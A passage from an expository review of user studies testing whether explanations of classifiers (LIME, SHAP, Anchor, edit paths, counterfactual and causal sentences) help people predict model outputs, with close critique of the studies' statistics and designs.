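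In the table, LIME has a significant gain on income records and the path doesn't, but those tests compare each method with zero, not with the other. LIME's gain is 6.0 points larger than the path's. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the half-width for the difference is √(8.83² + 10.08²), or about 13.4 points. LIME could be anywhere from 19 points better than the path to 7 points worse, so the table doesn't show that it is better. With the same difference, narrowing the interval until it just excluded zero would take about five times as many participants.

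The evidence that LIME helps at all is also weaker than p = .014 makes it look. Even if no explanation had any effect, an average of one result in twenty would fall below .05, and a strict correction for the ten comparisons by dataset would require a p-value below .005. The composite condition adds to the doubt because it included the LIME scores but gained only 0.33 points on income records. Participants rated it among the best explanations, but their ratings did not predict their accuracy. Perhaps the extra material obscured the useful part, or the group that had LIME alone did better by chance. The 10.9-point difference between the two conditions is within the range of chance for groups this small.

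The table also cannot show whether anyone learned where the boundary is, because Hase and Bansal report accuracy over all questions together. They don't separate questions that can be answered from the direction of an effect alone from those that require knowing the boundary's position.

### A bittersweet film

One item from the counterfactual test illustrates why a flipped sentence might not help. The classifier labeled the original review, "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", positive and the edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", negative. After reading their explanations, 7 of 13 participants predicted the change correctly. None of the explanations improved accuracy over the first round.

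The decision-boundary explanation ended at a different negative sentence: "A *sappy* film, simple in *link* but *unique* with human events." The path and the test sentence both replace "bittersweet" and "rich", but with different words. The path also replaces "form", while the test sentence instead replaces "human" with "devoid". To use the path, a participant has to decide whether the classifier treats "teary" like "sappy" and "vibrant" like "unique", and then guess the effect of "devoid". Hase and Bansal judge that it is hard to tell whether the two negative sentences are similar in the ways that matter to the classifier.

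A participant who understood the search could learn a little more from the chosen sentence. It has three edits, so none of the sampled sentences with only one or two edits can have changed the prediction. That would help with a test sentence containing a single changed word, but not here, where the test sentence also had three edits.

A participant who trusted LIME would wrongly expect no change. LIME listed five words, each with an absolute weight below 0.04, on top of a baseline of 0.91. The three words that the test changed were all on the list, but removing them from LIME's sum leaves more than 0.8, far above the 0.5 needed for a positive prediction. Anchor's rule applied only when the word "bittersweet" was present, so it gave no information about a sentence without it. The path at least showed that a few word swaps could turn this review negative.

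LIME did better on another review. The original said that a film "pretty much sucks" but has a funny moment or two, and the edit replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept "funny" and "moment". LIME gave those two words enough weight to keep the prediction positive, and the classifier's prediction did stay positive. Among participants given LIME or the prototype explanation, 3 of 6 were right before seeing it and 5 of 6 were right afterward. The useful information here was about words the edit kept, whereas a flipped sentence mostly gives information about changed words. A flipped sentence helps with a new edit only when the reader can connect its replacements with the new ones.

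In their talk on the paper, Hase and Bansal suggest that individual words are probably the wrong units for explaining a text classifier. They also want explanations to distinguish changes that are enough to alter the prediction from changes that are necessary to alter it. The path shows only that its three swaps together were enough to make the prediction negative, and many other edits could have done the same.

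### Memory and odd sentences

In the forward test, participants had to apply what they had learned from 16 explained examples without being able to see them. Some told Hase and Bansal that this was difficult. With up to four steps per example, a participant in the decision-boundary condition might have read 64 edits, each with its own margin. LIME showed up to five weighted features per example, or 80 weights in all. The same few features appear in every income record, so a reader can build up an impression of how education or age affects the prediction, whereas the important words in movie reviews are different nearly every time. This may partly explain why LIME, Anchor and the path all had higher estimates on income records than on reviews.

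The counterfactual test relies much less on memory, because participants see the explanation beside the question. Four of the five explanations had higher estimates in that test. The prototype explanation's estimate rose the most, from −2.64 to +9.53, and Hase and Bansal suggest that it may help only when people can see it next to the input. For the path, the difference was 3.4 points, which is very small compared with its intervals. Participants also started about 6.6 points lower in the counterfactual test, which left them more room to improve.

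Researchers have since tried to keep the forward test from depending on participants' memory. In their study of hotel reviews, Arora and colleagues mixed the training and test phases to ease this problem, which Hase and Bansal had reported.

A separate difficulty is that the edited sentences can be unnatural. To make a test sentence, Hase and Bansal replaced random words with words of similar meaning or use, as measured by GloVe, a set of numerical word representations. They made at most five replacements where possible and picked a result that had the prediction they needed. This can produce phrases that a film critic wouldn't write, such as "vibrant with devoid events". For income records, they used a cruder procedure, changing one to three randomly chosen values to other random values, which can produce combinations that rarely occur in real people.

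Hase and Bansal defend these inputs by saying that the classifier will do something with them and that they want to assess everything it does. That is reasonable for auditing the classifier, but less so for testing whether explanations help people in ordinary use, where strange sentences are rare. The text path also differs from the image methods that inspired it. Joshi and colleagues used a generative model so that every step would look like a plausible photograph, whereas the text path can include phrases like "simple in link". A reader's sense of what a sentence means is a poor guide to such phrases, and she may wonder whether the classifier reacted to the meaning or to the oddness.

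### Later tests

Other researchers have reused the before-and-after design with different explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies it to the explanations that language models give of their own answers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compares such self-explanations with feature-importance scores put into words. The 412 predictions Hase and Bansal collected appear to be the only direct human evidence on edit paths through text and tables.

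In the closest thing to a replication, Chen and colleagues ran Hase and Bansal's income task with LIME and Anchor, using small neural networks that they call agents as simulated participants. They left out the decision-boundary explanations, which show the edit paths, along with the prototype and composite explanations, saying that none had outperformed the standard methods. This is only partly right for the path. Its gain on income records was 5.27 points and Anchor's was 5.01, a negligible difference that gives no reason to keep Anchor and drop the path.

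| Information for each record | Agent, 16 training examples | Agent, 1,000 training examples | Hase and Bansal's participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full LIME display | 94.2% | 100% | 81.9% ± 8.8 |
| LIME weights only | 86.3% | 96.3% | – |
| Anchor | 89.2% | 93.7% | 75.8% ± 8.5 |
| No explanation | 82.3% | 88.7% | 70.7% ± 6.9 |

The agents rank the explanations in the same order as the people did, and Chen and colleagues take this as support for their method. But unlike the people in Hase and Bansal's forward test, each agent sees an explanation of the same record whose output it must predict. The full LIME display includes LIME's own estimate of that output, which largely gives away the answer. When the agent sees only the weights, its advantage after 16 examples shrinks from about 12 points to 4. The human figures also pool the forward and counterfactual tests, while the agents did only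 forward simulation.

Chen and colleagues also ran their own experiment with 80 people on Mechanical Turk, 20 per condition. Participants saw the height, length and predicted price of a piece of furniture and said whether a greater length would raise the price. They practised on 15 questions with feedback, then answered 15 without it. Participants with LIME scores got 69.4% right, compared with 48.6% for those with no explanation, 41.4% for those with SHAP and 45.7% for those with scores from a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. LIME's advantage over each of the others was statistically significant. An agent with only four training examples reached 92.9% with LIME and no more than about 56% in any other condition.

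LIME suits this question unusually well because the sign of its coefficient for length estimates whether the price rises or falls as length increases. A SHAP value compares the current length with typical ones, so it can be positive even where a further increase would lower the price. Chen and colleagues excluded counterfactual explanations from this experiment because a flipped case may change other features and leave length alone, or may change both measurements at once. An edit path would have answered the question whenever one of its steps lengthened the furniture, since the margin before and after that step shows the effect. It would not have helped when the search changed the height instead. Chen and colleagues describe how an agent could take in a counterfactual explanation, by joining the original and changed inputs into one longer list of numbers, but they did not test this.

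A larger automated test, *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), did include a kind of counterfactual. It used the language model GPT-4 in place of human participants to predict how likely two smaller language models were to answer "yes" to questions on twelve topics, such as hiring decisions and moral dilemmas. For each new question, GPT-4 received the ten most similar questions from a training set, with the smaller model's probabilities and an explanation for each, but no explanation of the new question itself. Some of the new questions contained phrases that never appeared in training, so copying the answer to a similar question would often fail.

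The counterfactual for a training question was the most similar question on which the model's probability of "yes" differed by more than 0.2. The answer doesn't have to flip, since a drop from 0.9 to 0.6 qualifies even though "yes" is still more likely. There are no steps between the two questions. Mills and colleagues scored predictions by their divergence from the true probabilities, so lower is better. On questions about harmful requests, the counterfactuals reduced the divergence from 0.11 to 0.09 for one model and from 0.11 to 0.08 for the other. On questions about the risks of advanced AI, they raised it slightly for both. Averaged over all topics, neither counterfactuals nor any other explanation beat the control without explanations. GPT-4's predictions did improve when Mills and colleagues supplied explanations they knew to be true, which shows that it could use a good explanation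 when it had one.

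## "If it had been different" compared with "because"

Hase and Bansal's five explanations differed in length, format and the method that produced them, so a difference in scores could have come from any of these. Psychologists have run more controlled comparisons, using one-sentence explanations that are all about the same input and feature and differ in little except form. For example, one group reads that a driver was over the alcohol limit because he drank 4 units, while another reads that he would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3.

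Holding two possibilities in mind may make counterfactual questions harder, but that effort could be an advantage in an explanation because it might help people see what the output depends on. In eye-tracking experiments, people look at several pictures when they hear a counterfactual but only one when they hear a causal statement.

### Over the limit

Warren and colleagues tested this with an invented app, SafeLimit, that predicted whether a person was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, set at 0.08%. The app used five features: units of alcohol, body weight, length of the drinking period, gender, and whether the person's stomach was full or empty. It estimated blood alcohol with the standard Widmark equation, which in its usual form divides the alcohol by body weight times a constant that is smaller for women, then subtracts an amount that grows with time.

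The 127 participants came from Prolific, a website for recruiting volunteers. In the training phase, they read the details of 40 people, one at a time, and judged whether each was over or under the limit, or answered "don't know". After each answer, they saw the app's output with one of three sentences. In the test phase, they judged 40 new people without seeing the output or a sentence. Half of the people they judged in each phase were over the limit.

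| Group | Example of the sentence in training | Accuracy, both phases | Right answers out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual (41 people) | John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4 | 63.6% | 50.9 |
| Causal (43 people) | John is over the limit because he drank 4 units | 61.4% | 49.1 |
| Control (43 people) | John is over the limit | 59.0% | 47.2 |

Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was statistically significant (p = .003). The causal group was almost exactly in the middle, and did not differ significantly from the counterfactual group (p = .245) or the control group (p = .186). Based on the reported means and standard deviations, the counterfactual group could plausibly be 1 to 8 percentage points better than the control group, and anywhere from 1.5 points worse to 6 points better than the causal group. Warren and colleagues also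 found a reliable trend across the three groups in the order shown, but this doesn't establish that each group differs from the next.

The lead over the control group is a little under 0.6 of a standard deviation, or less than 4 correct answers out of 80. The paper reports an effect size of 0.22, which does not fit its own figures. Everyone did rather badly, given that guessing between "over" and "under" would score 50%.

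The small lead is more surprising given the number of cases each group had to learn from. Every group, including the control group, saw the app's output for all 40 training cases. Each counterfactual sentence added a second labelled case on the other side of the decision boundary, so its readers had 80 cases to learn from. The causal sentences pointed to a feature but added no case. The extra cases were somewhat imprecise, because Warren and colleagues made them by changing a feature in fixed steps (1 unit, 15 minutes or 15 kg) until the output flipped, so a flipped case could lie almost 15 kg beyond the boundary.

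### A gain that did not grow

The counterfactual group's lead was about the same in training as in the test (p = .47 for a difference between the phases). This doesn't fit well with the idea that the sentences taught people the app's rule. Participants answered each training question before they read the sentence about it, so on the first question the groups could differ only by chance. If each sentence then taught people a little more about where the limit lay, the lead should have grown from zero over the 40 questions and been largest in the test. With steady growth, the average lead in training would be half the lead in the test.

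The counterfactual group's lead was as large in training as in testing, so it must have appeared early, after a handful of sentences. A few sentences can teach something general, such as that one unit is often enough to change the output, and can prompt people to study the figures more carefully. They are unlikely to teach people how weight, units and time trade off against one another. Warren and colleagues conclude that the counterfactuals raised accuracy in both phases without any learning from one to the other.

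The flat result doesn't rule out gradual learning either. If the lead had widened steadily, a lead of 4.6 points overall would have been about 3 points in training and 6 in the test. With 40 questions per phase and about 42 people per group, chance in individual answers could shift the measured change in the lead by nearly 5 points in either direction, so the experiment could easily have missed a widening of 3 points. The lead also lasted through the test phase, which had no explanations, so participants must have carried something over from training. Question-by-question accuracy during training would be more informative than the two averages, and the data are public.

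### Why gender was easier than weight

Participants in all three groups improved between training and test, but only on questions about gender and stomach fullness, which are categorical features (they take one of a few separate values). Accuracy hardly changed on the continuous features, which can take many values along a scale. In the test phase, people were more accurate about gender than about any other feature, and more accurate about stomach fullness than about weight or drinking time.

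Warren and colleagues attribute this to simplicity. The materials contained 60 different drinking times, 36 weights and 4 amounts of alcohol, but only two genders and two stomach states, and test accuracy rose as the number of values fell. They also cite older research in which people who imagined how an accident could have been avoided rarely changed a continuous quantity such as speed.

The way the cases were chosen suggests another reason. A case counted as a gender question only if changing the person's gender, and nothing else, flipped the app's output. The app estimates a higher alcohol level for a woman than for a man with the same details, so every woman in the gender questions must have been over the limit and every man under it. Likewise, in the stomach questions, everyone who drank on an empty stomach was over the limit and everyone who drank on a full one was under it.

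Only the test questions included a prompt telling participants which feature to consider. Someone told to consider gender could answer "over" for every woman and "under" for every man, and get all eight questions right without reading the other details. No such shortcut works for weight, because a person of 75 kg can be over or under depending on the other details. Accuracy on gender and stomach fullness went up in the test, in the control group as well as the others, so some of the apparent learning may be an effect of the prompt. A participant who relied on the gender shortcut would know very little about the boundary, since she would also put a woman over the limit after one small glass of wine.

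Warren, Byrne and Keane followed up on the two types of feature in *Categorical and continuous features in counterfactual explanations of AI systems* (2023), and published an extended version in 2024. Warren's doctoral thesis, *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), covers three experiments on counterfactual explanations, with 127, 136 and 211 participants. Its summary reports, in line with the first experiment, that counterfactuals improved understanding, did slightly better than causal explanations, and were easier to understand when they referred to categorical features. The advantage over causal explanations is more convincing because it had the same direction in all three experiments, but it is still small.

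Even if categorical explanations are easier to learn from, software will rarely find one to offer. In *"Better" Counterfactuals, Ones People Can Understand*, Warren, Smyth and Keane searched seven datasets for pairs of similar cases on opposite sides of the boundary. In the blood alcohol data, only 0.4% of the potential counterfactuals differed in a single categorical feature. In five of the other datasets, almost no pair with up to three differences included a categorical difference. They propose converting continuous differences into categories before showing them to people. That may make an explanation easier to remember, but it removes the figure a reader needs to predict a new case. If the lender told its rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with a "high" income instead of a "low" one, she would not learn that an income of 60 was enough.

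### Insulin rules, "why not" and grass

The sentences in the SafeLimit experiment each described one case, but a contrastive explanation can also give a rule, with the threshold that separates the fact from the foil. Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, compared such rules with examples, using an invented system that advised people with type 1 diabetes to take more or less insulin than usual. The system used a short list of thresholds. For example, it advised a lower dose for more than one unit of planned alcohol or more than 17 minutes of planned exercise, and a higher dose for less than six hours of sleep or a temperature above 26 °C. Three other factors, including mood, had no effect.

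The 45 participants did not have diabetes and imagined that they did. In 18 learning trials, each read about a situation with three factors and saw the system's advice. One group also read a contrastive rule, which gave the value at which the advice would have been different. Another saw two similar past situations, one where the same advice had been right and one where the other advice had been right. The rest had no explanation. Participants then read 30 new situations without advice, and for each they predicted the advice and picked the factor that had decided it.

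People who had read the rules were significantly better than both other groups at picking the decisive factor (p < .001). Examples did not significantly improve performance even on this task, compared with no explanation (p = .796). The three groups did not differ significantly at predicting the advice (p = .264). The paper prints the same F statistic, 14.8, for both tasks, which cannot be right because a p-value of .264 would need an F of about 1.4.

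It seems odd that people learned which factor mattered but did not predict the advice any better. Each factor pushes the dose in only one direction, so anyone who knows that alcohol was decisive should also know that the dose will be lower. Van der Waa and colleagues suspect that the situations were too intuitive. The group without explanations picked the right factor almost 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, so common sense probably led most people to the right advice as well. Participants also said they found it difficult to apply the explanations to new situations, and 18 trials may have been too few to work out a threshold from examples.

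The experiment was also small, with 15 people per group. If scores varied as much as they did in the SafeLimit experiment, a difference between two groups is uncertain by about 6 points either way, so an effect as large as the 4.6 points Warren and colleagues found would probably have gone unnoticed. The result is good evidence that contrastive rules teach people which factor matters, but only weak evidence that they don't help with prediction.

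The oldest comparison of this kind is by Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009), who tested four kinds of explanation. "Why" explanations gave the reasons for an output, "why not" explanations gave the reasons a different output had not occurred, and "how to" and "what if" explanations linked possible inputs to possible outputs. Warren and colleagues report that all four kinds helped people predict and diagnose what a system did, compared with no explanation, and that "what if" explanations were not appreciably better than the rest. Van der Waa and colleagues add that, in the same study, rules explaining why the system did something were more helpful than rules explaining why it did not do something else. This counts against the contrastive form, since a "why not" explanation has an explicit foil.

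Diagnosis means working backwards from an output to a cause. Someone who knows that the lender rejected an applicant with an income of 70 can work out that the applicant's debt was above 26.7, but only if they know the rule. *Counterfactual Explanations for Prediction and Diagnosis in XAI* (2022) compared prediction and diagnosis using a simulated system for predicting grass growth on dairy farms. It also compared counterfactuals about the past with "prefactuals", which describe how an outcome could be different in the future. The two differ in tense, but a reader can learn the same thing about the system from either. *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023) lists this study among recent experiments with mixed findings, along with those of Warren, van der Waa and Lage and their colleagues, and suggests that researchers may have tried counterfactuals on unsuitable tasks.

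### An app about chemicals

Most adults know that more drinks and less food make a person more likely to be over the limit. To find out how much of people's accuracy comes from such knowledge, Celar and Byrne (2023) paired the SafeLimit app with ChemSafe, which classified chemicals as safe or unsafe to handle. ChemSafe used the same cases and values under different names, with units of alcohol relabelled as pH and body weight as "occupational exposure limit". The two apps therefore had the same decision boundary, but participants had prior knowledge about only one of them.

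In their first experiment, 177 people read 16 cases, each with the app's decision and a counterfactual or causal sentence explaining it, and then predicted the app's decisions on 16 new cases. All the cases were close to the limit. Accuracy did not differ significantly between counterfactual and causal sentences (p = .71), in either the familiar or the unfamiliar domain. People still rated the counterfactuals as more helpful.

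The wording makes the tie less surprising. For the continuous features, the counterfactual sentences stated only that the person would have been over the limit with "more" units, and the causal ones stated that she had drunk "few". Neither gave a specific case with the opposite outcome, so readers could learn only the feature and the direction of its effect. A counterfactual is more informative than a causal sentence when it includes the changed value, as it did in Warren and colleagues' study.

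Celar and Byrne then repeated the prediction task with 184 new people and an app that was always wrong. The app reversed every decision, and its explanations reversed the effects to match, so that fewer drinks put a person over the limit. The percentages below are simulation accuracy.

| | Alcohol app | Chemicals app |
|---|---|---|
| App with correct decisions | 66% | 56% |
| App with reversed decisions | 42% | 52% |

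A participant who had learned the app's rule from the 16 cases would predict the reversed app as accurately as the correct one. Most people predicted what a sensible alcohol app would do, and scored below chance. The chemicals app was a fairer test because nobody could have strong expectations about it. People did barely better than guessing on that app.

The four figures also allow a rough estimate of how much people learned. The 42% on the reversed alcohol app becomes 58% when measured against the correct decisions. If prior knowledge pulls people towards the correct answer equally in both versions, and the 16 cases pull them towards whatever the app did, then prior knowledge alone would give 62%, halfway between 58% and 66%, and the cases moved people by 4 points. The same calculation for the chemicals app gives 52% from prior knowledge and 4 points from the cases, which is less than one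 question in 16. Since no group saw the cases without explanations, even those 4 points may come from the cases alone.

In one experiment, Celar and Byrne asked 173 people to imagine that the details were their own and to say whether they would be prepared to drive, or to handle the chemical. Those who had read counterfactuals agreed with the app more often than those who had read causal sentences (p = .03), but only in cases under the limit or safe to handle. In the dangerous cases, causal sentences worked better. In both kinds of case, the more helpful sentence mentioned the bad outcome: "she would have been over the limit if" for a safe case, and "she was over the limit because" for a dangerous one. This suggests that people learned from the warning, whichever form it came in. The experiment measured what people said they would do themselves, which may depend on how cautious they felt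 as well as on what they thought the app would decide. When Celar and Byrne repeated it with the reversed app, the two kinds of sentence worked equally well.

Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, reran the first of these experiments with seven language models as participants. The original experiment tested whether the domain, the kind of explanation, and the interaction between them affected helpfulness ratings, predictions and confidence, which gave nine statistical results. The two best models, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o Mini, matched six of the nine. The models agreed with people most on prediction, where Qwen 2 matched every result, and least on confidence.

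Agreement on prediction is not very impressive, because two of the three human results showed no effect, and a participant who ignored the explanations would reproduce both. Qwen also matched only the pattern of the human results, and its accuracy differed from people's, especially in the unfamiliar domain. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues add that the models' training data may have included the original study. More capable models would not necessarily be better stand-ins for people, because they could recognise the alcohol problem and calculate the answer.

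### Formulas in place of trained classifiers

SafeLimit was an equation with a cut-off, ChemSafe was the same equation with new labels, and the insulin adviser was a table of thresholds. None was a trained classifier, so one could object that the experiments show little about neural networks, whose decision boundaries are far more complicated.

It does not matter to the person making the predictions whether a programmer wrote the rule or a training algorithm found it. She sees inputs and outputs, and the rule stays fixed while she learns it either way. The rule's complexity does matter, but this makes the objection count against counterfactual explanations. If 40 sentences about a five-feature equation add fewer than 4 right answers in 80, the same number about a network with hundreds of features should add less. Hase and Bansal used trained networks, but their results were too uncertain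 to settle the matter.

A better version of the objection is that a formula for blood alcohol mostly does what people expect, so an explanation has little to correct. A trained classifier may have learned a strange but simple association, such as the one between hair colour and gender in one of Joshi and colleagues' classifiers. One flipped case might reveal an association nobody would have guessed, and people's predictions could become much more accurate. The reversed alcohol app is the closest these experiments come to such a classifier. Its rule was simple and very surprising, and all 16 explanations pointed to it, but people kept predicting sensible decisions. However, they may have assumed that the app was meant to be right, and they might have read the explanations differently if they had known it was faulty.

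The formulas may also have made the explanations better in one respect than they would be with a real classifier. Warren and colleagues could calculate exactly which single change would flip the output, and they discarded any case that no single change would flip. Van der Waa and colleagues wrote their explanations by hand and revised them with the help of designers. With a real classifier, software has to search for the flipped case, and what it finds may change several features at once.

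## Counterfactuals compared with feature importance

The SafeLimit experiments compared sentences that each named one feature. Software that explains trained classifiers often scores every feature instead, so developers deciding what to show people will usually choose between counterfactuals and feature importance. In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) gave counterfactuals and feature importance to randomised groups, then tested what each group had learned about the model.

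The study used two tasks. In one, 782 people judged whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people judged whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about reoffending than about trees. Each task had five groups, with about 156 people per group for reoffending and 112 for trees. One group saw no explanations. Two groups saw feature-importance scores, either for the model as a whole ("feature importance") or for the case being judged ("feature contribution", the kind of score that LIME and SHAP produce). Of the other two groups, one saw similar past cases and one saw a counterfactual.

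For each of 32 cases, participants predicted the real outcome, saw the model's prediction with any explanation, and then gave a final answer. A survey afterwards tested their understanding of the model and asked how well they felt they understood it. Hase and Bansal's participants had practised predicting the model itself, whereas these participants were trying to predict real outcomes for defendants and trees, and anything they learned about the model was incidental.

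### Nine questions about a model

In *Why not both?*, Papantonis and Belle (2023) adapted the understanding questions into nine multiple-choice questions of five kinds for their own experiment.

| Kind of question | Number | What the participant does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global importance | 2 | Picks the features with the most and least influence on the model | Importance |
| Local importance | 1 | Picks the feature with the most influence on one person's prediction | Importance |
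| Counterfactual thinking | 2 | Picks, from a list of changes to a person's details, one that would alter the prediction | Counterfactual simulation |
| Model simulation | 2 | Predicts the model's output for a person | Forward simulation |
| Error detection | 2 | Says whether the model's prediction for a person is correct | Knowledge of the true outcome as well as the model |

Only four of the nine questions involve predicting what the model will do. To see which explanation should help with which question, suppose two people study the lender's rejection of the applicant with an income of 45 and a debt of 20. One sees the applicant's SHAP scores, −20 for income and −24 for debt, along with the average applicant's details. The other is told that the applicant would have got the loan with an income of 60.

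| Question about the lender | Reader with the SHAP scores | Reader with the counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Which feature counted more against her? | Debt | Probably says income |
| Which of these would get her the loan: an income of 52, a debt of 12, or an income of 52 with a debt of 14? | The third, which raises her score most | Cannot choose between the second and third |
| Does the lender approve an applicant at (62, 20)? | Cannot tell without the threshold | Yes |
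| Does the lender approve an applicant at (54, 15)? | Cannot tell without the threshold | Cannot tell |

A reader with both explanations could answer all four.

The question about importance is hardly a fair comparison, because an importance method defines the correct answer. The reader with the counterfactual has seen that a change in income alone was enough, so they have good reason to call income important. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple case in which the two kinds of explanation disagree. Its model outputs yes when 0.45 × x₁ + 0.1 × x₂ is at least 0.5, and both features lie between 0 and 1. LIME scores the features 0.34 and 0.07, and SHAP scores them 0.69 and 0.28, so x₁ looks far more important. Importance scores derived from Wachter and colleagues' counterfactuals are 0.98 and 0.97. The near-tie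 makes sense because x₁ can add at most 0.45, so the output is never yes unless x₂ is at least 0.5. A test that averages importance questions with prediction questions will therefore tend to favour people who studied importance scores.

The second question in the lender table also inflates participants' scores. A participant who knows that one of the listed changes must work can pick the one that raises the classifier's score most, without any idea where the threshold is.

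Seeing the model's output for 32 cases makes up for much of what feature scores lack. Someone who has worked out the lender's weights, and has seen it reject an applicant who scores 55 and approve one who scores 63, knows that the threshold lies between those numbers and can classify nearly everybody. Feature scores should therefore do well on most of the questions in a test like this, at least for a model that is close to linear. Counterfactuals should help most with inputs close to a flipped case.

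### What the groups learned

In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) summarise Wang and Yin's results by task. On the reoffending task, feature importance and counterfactuals improved scores on the understanding questions by similar amounts. On the forest cover task, counterfactuals improved only how well people felt they understood the model, and feature importance produced no gain.

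Wang and Yin also report that explanations worked very differently on the two tasks, but they rank the explanations in a different order. The extended version of their paper, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2022), covers three experiments and two models of differing complexity. It judges explanations on whether they help people understand the model, recognise when it is uncertain, and trust it to the right degree. According to its abstract, many explanations met none of these criteria when people knew little about the subject, but on the more familiar task feature contribution met more of them than the other explanations did, even for a complex model. Because only one of the three criteria is understanding, feature contribution could come first overall and still do no better than counterfactuals on that criterion.

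"Feature importance" in the summary is also ambiguous, since Wang and Yin tested both scores for the whole model and scores for single cases. Papantonis and Belle report that, in the same experiment, local explanations improved measured understanding and global ones improved felt understanding. If so, the equal gains on reoffending probably came from counterfactuals and per-case scores, which are both local. The two summaries are harder to reconcile on felt understanding, which improved with global explanations according to Papantonis and Belle but with counterfactuals, for forest cover, according to the other summary.

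"Similar" overall scores could also hide real differences on particular kinds of question. If two questions tested forward simulation, as in Papantonis and Belle's version, a group of 156 people gave 312 answers. For questions that people get right about half the time, the difference between two such groups is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way, or about 9 for the forest-cover groups. Counterfactuals could therefore be several points better on forward simulation and several points worse on importance, and the total scores would be the same. The reoffending result is good evidence that neither type of explanation is useless on a familiar subject, but it does not show whether the two types teach different things.

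Explanations helped more on the familiar task, which is a little surprising because people had less to learn there. This may be because an explanation is easier to remember when it fits something the reader already believes. Most people can explain why earlier arrests would raise a prediction of reoffending, but few could say why a particular slope would favour spruce. Celar and Byrne's participants had the same trouble with the unfamiliar chemicals app.

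### Scores against no scores, question by question

Papantonis and Belle report results for each kind of question, but they had no counterfactual group. Their 112 participants, recruited on Mechanical Turk, judged whether people in US census records earned more than $100,000. (The researchers raised this threshold from the original $50,000 to allow for inflation.) The model used eight features and was right 82% of the time. One group saw only the model's predictions, a second also saw its confidence, and a third saw both of these and how reliable the model was for each class. The fourth group saw all of this plus SHAP scores, for the individual case and averaged over the data. Each participant had 12 practice cases and 16 main ones before the nine questions.

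The group with SHAP scores did significantly better than the group with predictions alone on global importance, counterfactual thinking and model simulation. No group differed significantly from the predictions-only group on error detection. So seeing only what pushed each prediction up or down also helped people predict outputs and recognise which edits would change them, as the lender example suggests it should.

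The most striking result is for local importance, where 64.3% of the SHAP group picked the right feature and nobody in the other three groups did. Each group had about 28 people, so if the roughly 84 people without SHAP scores had guessed at random among the eight features, about ten would have been right. They must have shared a mistaken idea of what the model relied on, and the scores corrected it for most of those who saw them.

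The prediction results are less certain. Each group had 28 people answering two questions, or 56 answers, so a difference between groups had to be about 19 percentage points to reach significance. Significant differences in an experiment this small tend to be overestimates. Only the SHAP group had to answer at least two of three comprehension questions correctly to stay in the sample, so some of the gain may come from excluding the least attentive people.

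VanNostrand and colleagues describe two further experiments that compared feature scores with no explanation. Cheng and colleagues showed people scores for individual college admissions decisions. Their participants did better on three simulation tasks but didn't feel they understood the model better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that global importance helped people predict a model but made them worse at noticing its mistakes. The evidence that feature scores improve forward simulation is therefore broader than Hase and Bansal's one significant result for LIME. But it comes from comparisons with no explanation, which leaves open whether a counterfactual would have helped as much.

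### Flipping an output with the weights in view

In a multiple-choice test, people can rank the changes on offer. Rawshan and colleagues removed that help by asking people to flip the output with the smallest possible change to one attribute. Their experiment had no counterfactual explanations either, but it shows how well people can find the decision boundary using feature weights.

The 340 participants predicted the output of a small neural network for wines or mushrooms in 40 trials and then edited inputs in another 40. One group studied the weights of a linear model that imitated the network, another studied a decision tree that imitated it, and a third saw a mixture. Participants could see the explanation in some trials and had to remember it in others. The classes had the neutral names "Type 1" and "Type 2", so that participants could rely less on common sense about poison or quality.

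The weights came with a constant, and the class depended on whether the total was above or below zero, so the display, unlike SHAP scores, included the threshold. In the lender's case it would give 2 × 45 − 3 × 20 − 60 = −30, and the participant could divide the missing 30 by the weight of 2 to find that the applicant needs 15 more income. Some participants in an earlier interview study did this kind of division. One needed to remove 290 from a total, divided by a weight of 90, and concluded that the answer was "3 point something". When the weights were hidden, people didn't attempt the division. They remembered the direction and rough size of the attributes' effects, and changed the strongest attribute until the change felt big enough.

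This rough memory was fairly useful for forward simulation. On the wines, participants who had studied weights predicted 72.3% of outputs correctly with the explanation hidden, compared with 63.9% for those who had studied the tree. The tree group reached 74.8% when they could see the tree, so its thresholds were useful but hard to remember. On the mushrooms, where the relationships were less linear, the tree group did better than the weights group while the explanations were visible, at 78.7% compared with 65.6%.

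Editing was much harder. People flipped the network's output in 43.6% of wine trials with weights and in 26.8% with the tree. On the mushrooms, success rates did not differ significantly between explanations.

Poor arithmetic is only part of the explanation. Rawshan and colleagues fitted a computer model of participants' reasoning to each person's answers. In that model, the strategy of dividing the missing score by the weight succeeded only 47.3% of the time on wines and 48.9% on mushrooms. The lender example shows why careful calculation could fail about half the time. Suppose the imitation puts the threshold at 55 when it is really 60. A participant who makes the smallest change that should work raises the income to 57.5, which scores 55, and the lender still refuses. If the imitation puts the threshold at 65, she raises the income to 62.5 and succeeds. When the errors fall equally in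 both directions, the smallest edits work about half the time, however good the imitation is elsewhere. The researchers had chosen inputs on which the imitation agreed with the network 90% of the time, but the instruction to change as little as possible led people to the region where the two disagree. In the computer model, edits that overshot by more succeeded more often.

A counterfactual explanation computed from the network itself would avoid this problem for the input it explains, since the network does give the changed input the other output. That is the strongest practical reason to expect counterfactuals to beat weights on editing tasks, but it gives less reason to expect an advantage on new inputs. Some of Rawshan and colleagues' participants repeated an edit from an earlier trial on new inputs, and in the computer model this was the least successful strategy. A reader of counterfactuals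 may be tempted to do the same. Raising the income by 15 gets the applicant at (45, 20) her loan, but the same change would raise the score of an applicant at (40, 22) from 14 to 44, and she would still be rejected. Weights would at least show the reader that the second applicant starts with a lower score.

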